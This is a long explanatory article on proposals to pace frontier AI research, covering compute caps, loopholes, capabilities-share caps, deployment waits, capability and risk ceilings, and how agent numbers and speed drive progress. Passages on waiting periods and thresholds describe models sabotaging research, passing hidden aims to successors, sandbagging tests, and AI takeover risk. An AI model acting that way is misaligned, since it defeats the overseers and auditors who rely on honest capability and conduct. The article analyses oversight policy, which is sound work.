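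Even very strict caps excluded only about half of the 36 improvements. One cap limited operations to the 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP that Construction Physics estimates was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The reference fleet uses that much in a little over three days. The other cap limited hardware to eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 83 minutes of the fleet's computation. Nine of the improvements took almost no operations, because they were faster ways to calculate the same result and needed no trained model to show that they worked. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

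The estimates are too low because Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers, leaving out failed attempts, the earlier research on which each paper built, and later tests at full scale. Barnett also checked whether each improvement would have fitted under the cap by itself, but a company would have to fit all its projects and its agents into one allowance. Barnett's example cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month would run the reference fleet for about 35 hours.

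However, researchers with less computation would use it more carefully and look for improvements that take little of it to find. The data also exclude anything companies have kept secret and everything that happens after pre-training.

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which helps to explain why Scher and colleagues would restrict some research directly as well as the computation for it. Barnett also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, so he had no obvious reason to want this result. But he also finds that the number of operations used for a typical improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for 2028 will be around 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap could plausibly prevent work on that scale.

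### Computation outside the limit

Distillation, storage and routing all reduce the computation that a piece of work needs. A company can also move part of the work to where the limit doesn't apply. Suppose a company with 1,000 agents runs 500 on its own chips and pays another company to run the rest. It reports 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, but its agents use 6.9 × 10²⁰. A regulator can lower the limit when efficiency improves, but doing so here would only move more of the work elsewhere. The rule has to cover the computation a company buys as well as the computation it runs on its own chips.

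Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, regards this as a weakness of almost any limit on inputs to AI research, including limits that don't mention computation. Dean and Larsen consider outside computation one of the most worrying loopholes because a company can slip into using it without lying outright. They would require each company to state explicitly that it does no such work elsewhere.

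The sellers could keep records too. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do, but these were designed for training, where a few large customers book chips for a long time. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. The amount of rented computing is already quite uncertain for whole countries. ChinaTalk's two independent estimates of China's computing capacity both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the site considers the figure reliable only to within a factor of ten, partly because nobody knows how much Chinese companies rent abroad.

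A rule that applies only to units above a certain size creates a different boundary problem, because a company can avoid the rule by dividing its work into smaller units. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, has warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that he proposes capping China's total computing capacity at 10 percent of America's, taking memory and network speed into account.

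MIRI found a gap of this kind in its own draft. The agreement would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work together. The last condition already prohibited distributed training, in which many small clusters each process part of the data and combine their results over slower connections. But each small cluster could stay below the registration threshold, so an inspector who found one would have had no clear violation to cite.

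After reviewing published experiments and simulating larger training runs, MIRI added a second threshold, which also requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this threshold nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run at the scale of leading models and requires five times as many clusters, which makes discovery more likely. The estimates are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates to sizes that nobody has tried, but the reasoning is sound for training, which needs a great deal of memory and constant communication.

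Agents are easier to divide. The reference fleet runs on four groups of 13 H100s, and each group can write its text without the others. Each has 1,040 gigabytes of memory, so it falls below both of MIRI's thresholds. Groups in four different cities would form one cluster only if agents on the same research programme count as "networked to perform workloads together", which is unclear from the definition. A limit on the company's total computation would cover all four groups if the regulator knew they were working for the same company.

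## Limits on purpose, waiting time, capability or risk instead of quantity

A limit on total computation lets the company choose which uses to cut. Dean and Larsen describe an example company that uses 64 percent of its computation for capabilities research and 21 percent to serve customers, with the rest going to safeguards, other research and idle chips. If a regulator halved the total, the company could put all the remaining computation into capabilities research. That research would then shrink by only about a fifth, from 64 percent of the old total to 50 percent, while customers and safeguards would get nothing. No company could do without revenue for long, but one that thought the next model would determine who won the race might well cut customer service first.

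The main objection to limiting a raw quantity is that it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. The reference fleet has 800 requests in progress whether its agents are answering customers' questions or building the next model, but pacing is supposed to slow only the second activity. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also published Dean and Larsen's plan, suggests that the computation freed by a slowdown would be better used to earn money from existing models and study how to make them safe. Rules that favour those uses need a way to identify them, and a server's count of requests or operations doesn't show what the work is for.

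### A cap on the share used for capabilities research

The log of GPU-hours that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 would also show what each piece of work was for. The entry for a research job would include its owner, its code and data, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started. The entry for a customer's request would include the account, the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript. Because the entry for each research job would record what launched it, an auditor could follow a piece of work through a chain of subagents without deciding how many agents there are.

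AI classifiers and people then sort the workloads. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training, and the company's own agents when they help with any of these. Customer conversations that the company later trains on count too. The company publishes the resulting shares, and an independent auditor checks them.

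| Use of computation | Example without pacing | Example with pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the share that a cap would limit, which falls from 66 percent to 20 percent in this example. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The estimate assumes that such a period is coming and that its timing depends heavily on research computation. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want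 governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

The reference fleet provides a rough check on that year. Suppose the fleet does all of the company's capabilities research, and its 53 chips are 66 percent of the company's total of about 80. A 15 percent cap would leave the fleet 12 chips, enough for some 230 agents. But because the cap is a share of the total, the company could use more chips for research if it added chips overall. With about 350 chips, most of them serving customers, it could run all 1,000 research agents. If the company expanded as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, 3.3-fold a year, it would reach that total in 15 months.

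Without the cap, the fleet would also have grown during those 15 months, so the cap keeps the company's research computation about 15 months behind. This is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate, although research doesn't advance in step with computation and the agreement may be a coincidence. A share cap also can't hold research at a fixed level, because a company that wants more research only has to serve more customers, or buy cheap old chips and give them work of little value. An absolute maximum, which AI Futures Project mentions as an alternative to a percentage, would remove this incentive.

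#### Safety research that also improves capabilities

The hardest boundary to draw in the proposal is between capabilities research and everything else. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also a better research agent. A method that halves the cost of answering customers also halves the cost of running the reference fleet. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, both count as capabilities research. They admit that their definition isn't crisp, but say the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use the other categories for work with large effects on capabilities.

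That reply doesn't make the judgement much easier, because the effect of an experiment is often unclear until someone has done it. The broad definition could also discourage safety research that has useful side effects. If this research comes out of the same 15 percent as everything else, a company that wants to stay competitive will probably drop it before it drops a training run.

Dean and Larsen put misclassification alongside outside computation among the loopholes that worry them most, and they propose the same explicit statement for it. Each fortnightly disclosure would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the computation they use. If a fraction f of that computation really belongs to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is

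1 − (1 − f)³⁰

If a company puts a tenth of its computation in the wrong category, the chance that a sample includes one of the miscategorised projects is 96 percent. With a fiftieth, the chance is 45 percent, but over a year there would be 26 samples, and the company would almost certainly have to describe at least one of the projects. It is less certain that a reader would recognise the project as miscategorised, because the company writes the description.

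Dean and Larsen consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown once companies have a strong reason to look for gaps. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then, though this is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate. How much the error matters depends on what the 6 percent refers to. If it means 6 percent of all the company's computation, a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research computation than the cap allows. If it means 6 percent of the reported share, the true figure would be at most about 16 percent.

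The proposal also relies on the law to deter false reports. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring real liability. They expect chief executives who face that liability to check their own companies carefully. The remaining risks they list include deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

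### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

Three months earlier, AI Futures Project had proposed pursuing the same aim by setting minimums for other uses of computation instead of a cap on capabilities research. Its post sets out four options for the US government to introduce, roughly in order of difficulty. The first is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computation for outside customers. The second allows some research, but requires companies to use at least 70 percent of their computation for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research, a third of what Dean and Larsen's cap would permit.

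A minimum for customers seems easier to check than a maximum for research, because a customer is outside the company and has an account. But a company can also use sales to customers to further its research. It could sell model access to a contractor who uses it to produce training data, then buy the best results. It could also train on ordinary customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would make companies promise to do neither, give auditors wide access to the company, and legally protect employees who report violations. Dean and Larsen would permit training on customers' conversations but count the computation as capabilities research.

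A ban on buying AI-generated data might not cover every version of this. A contractor could run the reference fleet's 1,000 agents through a customer account and sell the company finished code or experimental results instead of data. The fleet would then count towards the 70 percent minimum while doing the work the minimum was meant to displace. AI Futures Project would have auditors check that supposed service to outsiders is genuine, but here the customer is real and has paid, so the auditor would have to find out who benefits from the work. If the customer had an agreement that its conversations wouldn't be stored, the auditor would have no transcripts to check.

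Even the full pause has weaknesses. A company could generate large amounts of data before the pause begins and train on it afterwards, and its human researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems but says the company would still have no computation for training a new frontier model.

The 25 percent for safety research would face the same difficulty as Dean and Larsen's definition if a regulator had to judge what counts as safety. AI Futures Project avoids most of this difficulty by requiring companies to publish their code and results. A company that used this computation to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. An auditor then only has to check that the company has published the work.

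Publication can also make safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments use a company's latest models and methods, which it won't want to reveal. The post would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that would disclose how a model is built, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. These exemptions could let a company keep some capability gains to itself, since rivals could make little use of a finding that works only with an unpublished design. As a safeguard, AI Futures Project would give the auditors the unedited records and instruct them to make sure that any progress on capabilities gets published. It would also start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it only after the arrangement had been shown to work.

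To estimate the effect, AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model and assumed that the minimums would begin when AI systems could fully automate software engineering. Its team's median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. It also assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computation spent directly on them. In effect, a fifth of the safety allocation would go to capabilities, doubling the capabilities research that gets through. No measurement supports the 5 percent, so the forecasts depend on a guess about the boundary between safety and capabilities research, which is the hardest boundary to police.

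Another weakness of constant shares, according to the post, is that they gain most of their time while AI systems are still relatively weak. Its authors would rather have that time later, when haste is more dangerous and the systems themselves could help with safety research. Dean and Larsen's cap would have the same weakness unless the government lowered it as models improved.

### Making new models wait

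A company can also do research at full scale with older models. AI Futures Project's third option would allow AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, and the project's best guess for that wait is nine months. If a company finished a new model every four months, the reference fleet would always be two or three models behind, but all 1,000 agents could keep working with the same number of requests and the same amount of computation.

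The waiting period is meant to stop a new model from influencing its successors before people understand it. A model with aims of its own might sabotage research or train the next model to share those aims, and the delay gives people time to notice. AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than minimum shares at first, but slower progress once models become very capable. The rule may also appeal to people who doubt that new models will add much to AI research, because if they are right, banning the use of those models would do little to slow it.

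Dario Amodei has proposed a shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but includes a speed limit on self-improvement in its five principles for legislation. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

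Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and covers research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström, who thinks development has to stop altogether, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

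A rough calculation supports him on the size of the delay. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but research would continue with the previous model during each wait, so the company would lose less time than that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, two weeks without AI help would set the company back about a week, and two weeks with a slightly older model would set it back less. Even a 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 45 days per model.

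These figures would rise if each new model sped up research much more than the last, which is the situation the wait is designed for. According to The Straits Times, Amodei defends the 14 days by saying that even a limited delay prevents a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also describes the trial as an experiment and says that self-regulation isn't enough.

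#### When a model is new, and when the clock starts

A rule that requires a waiting period before a new model is used must define what counts as a new model. Companies change their models continually, and a company could release a large improvement as a series of updates, each too small to require a wait on its own. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Wang (2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, not with the version just before it. Suppose the rule applied to any gain of at least 5 points on a capability test, and each update added 2. The third update would be 6 points above the last model that completed its wait, so it would have to wait.

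The company would also have to prove when the wait began. Under Wang's proposal, it would send an auditor a hash of each saved version, or checkpoint, before using it. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and any change to the weights changes the code. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use is the one the company registered, without receiving the weights. A company that wrongly claimed a model was too weak to be covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model already at large.

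Each checkpoint has its own wait, so registering a half-trained model doesn't shorten the wait for the finished one. But a company could reduce the rule's burden by registering a checkpoint every few days. With a wait of 14 days, it would always have a checkpoint that had completed its wait and lacked only about the last two weeks of training. Under Anthropic's commitment, the 14 days begin after training ends.

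Wang would let the company keep training a model during the model's waiting period. A rule that also stopped training would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and would leave them with a stock of untried improvements to apply all at once later. But much of current training involves giving the model tasks and rewarding good attempts. If some of those tasks were real research problems, the company could have a waiting model do useful research and call it training. An auditor would have to check the tasks as well as the hash.

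The exemption for safety work raises the same question as a cap on capabilities research. The company could also arrange its work around the exemption. Suppose half of the reference fleet works on safety research and half on capabilities research. For the first two weeks, the company gives the new model to the 500 safety agents and leaves the other 500 on the old one. All 1,000 agents stay busy, and the company loses only the new model's advantage in capabilities research during that time. AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse. It suggests requiring companies to do all safety research within the published allocation, so that nobody has to decide whether a particular use of a new model is really for safety.

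Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that, for now, Anthropic alone draws the line between capabilities and safety work, and that nobody outside can audit the dates. It argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because they never saw the original schedule. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei's plan includes outside evaluators with access like an employee's, who could check such dates. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says the companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

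#### Waiting for the public release

Everyone can see when a model is publicly released. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, the models Anthropic's staff could use averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the capability index in METR's report. His rule would close that gap for models that do research. He concedes that the rule alone wouldn't be enough to pace development. Unless the rule defined a release, a company could also technically comply by releasing a model at a very high price or to a handful of customers.

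Delaying only public release can widen the gap between the models a company uses and those available to the public. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public unless the company also delays its development and internal use. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release for months in 2026. If a company keeps using such a model for research during a safety delay, it can develop the next model with it while the public still has only the older one.

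In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge a cap on capabilities research to be about as good as a wait or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. They would ideally have both, because the cap slows research at once and the wait has more of its effect later. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would support that one. Dean also helped write the cap proposal, so his doubts that a cap is better should count for more than his preference for it.

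### Thresholds for capability and risk

Caps and waits slow companies down whether or not their models are dangerous. In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would wait until a company crossed a threshold before giving it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that slowing companies down would do more good than harm, so they want any measure to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

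This order reduces the harm from acting too early, but the regulator has to recognise the threshold in time. A company approaching it could keep people formally in charge of steps that its agents now do, and report that its research was not yet automated. Fist and colleagues would respond with more openness and better expertise inside government. They want companies to share how far they have automated their research, but don't want a law that forces companies to publish it. They would reserve legal requirements for risk management and related matters. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the US government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Such reports could show that something had gone wrong without showing how much of the research was being done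 by agents.

The plan's second boundary, between the riskiest research and the rest, restricts less work than the one between capabilities and safety. A company could keep improving a model's translation, for example, while shifting resources away from automating its own research. That would spare much harmless work, but the same general training often improves both translation and the ability to automate research.

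Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computation. According to Diario TI, he would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless their safety measures had improved to match. The essay gives no figures for these levels, which a qualified agency would set. In June, Anthropic had proposed rules for developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also exceed a certain level of revenue or research spending. The Decoder reported that the company eventually wanted to replace the computation threshold with one based on capability.

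For the reference fleet, a capability threshold removes the advantage of a more efficient model. If the newer model with 50 billion active parameters is as capable as the old one, both are above the threshold or both are below it. But a company whose model is below the threshold could run 10,000 agents instead of 1,000. Tests of a single agent could also miss what a large group can do, as in the Hugging Face attack.

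A company could also train a model to perform badly on the tests that matter, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, or by using AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. Together, these methods require access to the model and the records, not just test scores.

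#### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit risk directly. The government would appoint several outside groups with employee-level access to each company. Each group would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and a weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below a ceiling. The number of agents, their speed and their computation would matter only if they affected the estimates. Assessors might accept 1,000 agents under close monitoring and reject 100 without it. A company could also earn permission to go faster by adopting a safer but less efficient design. A cap on research computation would give it no reason to do this.

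The post suggests an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month as an example. It assumes that, at full speed, the most dangerous period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that AI systems would irreversibly take over. With the ceiling in place, the chance might fall to 40 percent. If each of c companies has a monthly risk r for m months, and the risks are independent, the total is

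total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^(c × m)

If three companies each run a monthly risk of 1 percent for 18 months, the total risk is 42 percent, close to the post's target. But the ceiling is meant to slow companies down, and if it stretched the 18 months to three years, the same monthly risk would total 66 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would then require a monthly ceiling about half as high. A monthly limit therefore has to become stricter as the slowdown succeeds, or should be replaced by a limit on total risk over the whole period.

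The post contrasts its 1 percent limit with US rules for aircraft, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can estimate such chances from tested components and long records of flights. There is no similar record of AI takeovers, and two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the risk. METR's existing risk report on AI companies, which AI Futures Project cites as a precedent, contains no numerical estimate of risk.

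A company under a risk ceiling would focus on persuading the assessors. Mowshowitz raises this problem with Amodei's plan, which would require companies to produce a risk report whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Amodei would have outsiders audit the reports and let regulators block unsafe training or use, but Mowshowitz asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether the reports were good enough.

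AI Futures Project regards a risk ceiling as the best regime if competent people run it, and the easiest to corrupt if they don't. A government could use inflated risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that the assessors were biased. By contrast, an auditor who finds that a company has used 30 percent of its computation for research under a 15 percent cap can cite the logs, though the company may still dispute which jobs were research.

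## Whether numbers, speed or computation produce capability

A limit on agents, requests or computation covers only one quantity, unlike a ceiling on risk. It slows AI development only if that quantity produces the progress people are worried about and the company can't compensate by increasing another.

So far, the reference fleet's work has consisted of separate tasks, and 500 agents at double speed complete as many of them as 1,000 at the original speed. This comparison suits customer service, where each question can be answered independently. But agents looking for a better way to train the same model will sometimes try the same idea twice, and some can't start until others have finished. For that kind of work, it matters whether a company has more agents or faster ones.

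### A simple model

A common way to describe the difference is

research output = N^λ × serial speed

Here N is the number of agents working at once, and serial speed is how fast each agent completes steps that must be done in order. The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how well the work divides among agents. If λ is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many agents to double the output, and if λ is 0, extra agents add nothing.

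The exponent, λ, comes from economists who study how adding researchers affects research. They call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, according to Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher whom Understanding AI quotes. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the estimates for human teams. But λ may change as a group grows. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses figures equivalent to a λ of 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. At the other extreme, Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4.

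Suppose a regulator halves the reference fleet's simultaneous requests and the company serves each request twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, the result is

(1/2)^0.5 × 2 ≈ 1.41

The limited fleet does about 41 percent more research than before. With λ = 1, the two changes cancel and output stays the same. The limit therefore fails to slow research in both cases. It doesn't necessarily speed research up, because a company that can gain 41 percent by running fewer, faster agents has a reason to do so without any limit.

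The gain is smaller if we include the time agents spend using tools. As in the earlier example, 600 agents then share the 400 requests, and each works 1.67 times as fast as before. With λ = 0.5, output rises by 29 percent. The gain shrinks further if agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments, falling to about 15 percent if each hour of writing leads to an hour of waiting.

The next table compares several ways of running the fleet. It uses the earlier example, in which a group of 13 H100s serves either 200 requests at normal speed or 50 at double speed, and excludes tool time. Research output is relative to the original fleet.

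| Requests and speed | FLOP per day | GPU-hours per day | Output, λ = 0.5 | Output, λ = 0.7 | Output, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at normal speed | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 1,248 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 400 at normal speed | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 624 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 400 at double speed | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 2,496 | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 200 at double speed | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1,248 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100 at double speed | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 624 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

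A limit on FLOP is weaker for research than for separate tasks. With λ = 0.5, a company with half its old allowance of FLOP could keep all its chips, run 200 requests at double speed and do as much research as before. The chips would spend more of their time waiting for memory, but a FLOP limit doesn't count that time. A limit on GPU-hours prevents this. If the regulator halves the GPU-hours, the company loses 29 percent of its research at either speed with λ = 0.5, and with a higher λ, switching to fewer, faster requests makes the loss larger.

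Even so, to halve research output by limiting only the number of agents, the regulator would have to reduce it from 1,000 to 250 if λ is 0.5, and to about 100 if λ is 0.3.

### Fast workers and slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the value of speed with a thought experiment about three companies that use the same total computation, 10 million H100-years. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers who have a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than the median at a leading company, and they have only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers who get the equivalent of 50 years because they work 50 times as fast.

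Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. They argue that anyone who accepts this should expect a similar jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast.

The three companies differ in speed, size and quality, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The exponents allow a cleaner comparison. Suppose one company has 200,000 researchers for a week and another has 4,000 for 50 weeks, which is the same total labour. The larger staff would produce 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times as much per week, but the smaller staff has 50 times as long, so the smaller staff would produce about 15 times as much in total. In one week, the larger staff can run a great many experiments but has little time to learn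 from the results and plan new ones, which the smaller staff can do many times over in 50 weeks.

By the simple formula, AutomatedCorp is about 160 times as productive as NormalCorp, even before counting its better researchers, but Greenblatt and Lifland guess only 20 times. The formula leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which is the same for all three companies. Faster researchers with no more chips than before soon have to wait for results. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, the researchers use only a fifth of the company's computation. The formula therefore probably overstates what a company gains from speed in AI research. A limit on total computation also restricts experiments, which need computation that faster or more numerous researchers can't replace.

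Critics could go further and argue that companies already balance labour against computation, so that much more labour would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computation available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless. But that growth was gradual and researchers had time to change how they worked, so it is weaker evidence about a company whose agents suddenly become 50 times as fast.

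### What more agents add

Naam's October 2026 review of experiments with parallel agents distinguishes how quickly a group can solve a problem from how hard a problem it can solve, both of which can be called "capability". Adding agents often increases speed, but it does much less to help the group solve harder problems. He finds that gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as the group grows, and may stop altogether.

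Naam ranks the possible returns from strongest to weakest. With linear returns, twice the input gives twice the output. With a power law, output grows as the input raised to some exponent below 1, so doubling the output takes 32 times the input at an exponent of 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams fits logarithmic returns or something weaker. With logarithmic returns, if ten times as many agents added five points to a test score, halving the number of agents would lower the score by only about 1.5 points.

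But a test score can't rise above 100 percent, so scores have to level off eventually even if the agents' output keeps growing. Scores therefore don't translate directly into λ, which concerns how much research gets done in a given time. Naam wishes there were more data and expects to revise his view.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI summarises, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, a group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30. The smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so a limit on the number of agents would have delayed the result without preventing it.

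The same may be true of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Noam Brown, who leads much of the company's public discussion of groups of agents, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000. He said OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. He credited less than a tenth of the result to the group and most of the rest to the underlying model. If λ was 0.5, 1,000 agents would have taken about 280 hours instead of 88, or about eight days longer.

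Naam also reports a figure from inside OpenAI, where researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1. This exponent isn't a measure of λ, because many tokens go into work other than experiments, and an experiment may have become larger or better. The figure does suggest that something other than agents' output, perhaps chips or human attention, limited the number of experiments.

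Results from other experiments differ on how large a group should be. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata* describes an experiment in which researchers from NTT Research and Harvard had agents identify a national flag when each could see only part of it. The agents exchanged guesses until at least 85 percent of them agreed for three rounds, or until they ran out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups lacked evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. Research rarely requires most participants to agree, so 16 is unlikely to be the best size in general.

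A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, gives more reason to worry about groups of agents. According to Understanding AI, teams of agents outscored single agents on some tests even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources, and there was one task that only a team completed. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, as is the case in much AI research. If the result holds more widely, a limit on the number of agents could prevent some achievements instead of just delaying them, but the evidence so far comes from a few examples.

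### A ceiling on useful agents

In the formula with λ, adding agents always helps a little. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues that at any given time, adding agents beyond a certain number doesn't help at all. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

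He calls the means of dividing up such work "parallelization technology". It includes tools for coordinating agents, and simulators that let people test many changes at once. The research effort that counts is then

effective research effort = min( available effort , effort that people and agents can coordinate )

Suppose the reference fleet's software could make good use of only 400 agents on one research problem. A limit of 500 agents would not slow the company's work, and λ would be 0 for every agent above 400. The company would gain more by improving its coordination software than by adding agents, and a limit on agents wouldn't restrict those improvements.

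Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. The first is that experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, such as the successive updates to a model in a training run. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each one. The second is that agents have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI agents may be better at this than people, since new ones can start with the same weights and history and share their records without years of training. Trammell expects a large improvement when agents take over the research, followed by a new ceiling.

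Whether the ceiling matters to a regulator depends on how fast it rises. If coordination improves at least as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, extra agents remain useful, and rapid self-improvement can proceed as in the usual economic models. If coordination improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the acceleration happens later. If it improves more slowly than technology as a whole, progress may speed up but not keep accelerating indefinitely, even without a regulatory limit.

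Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and seeing how far they get in a fixed time. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also ask for experiments because they consider the existing data and assumptions shakier than most people realise. A regulator could learn from Trammell's test at what size a group stops benefiting from more agents, at least for that problem and that software.

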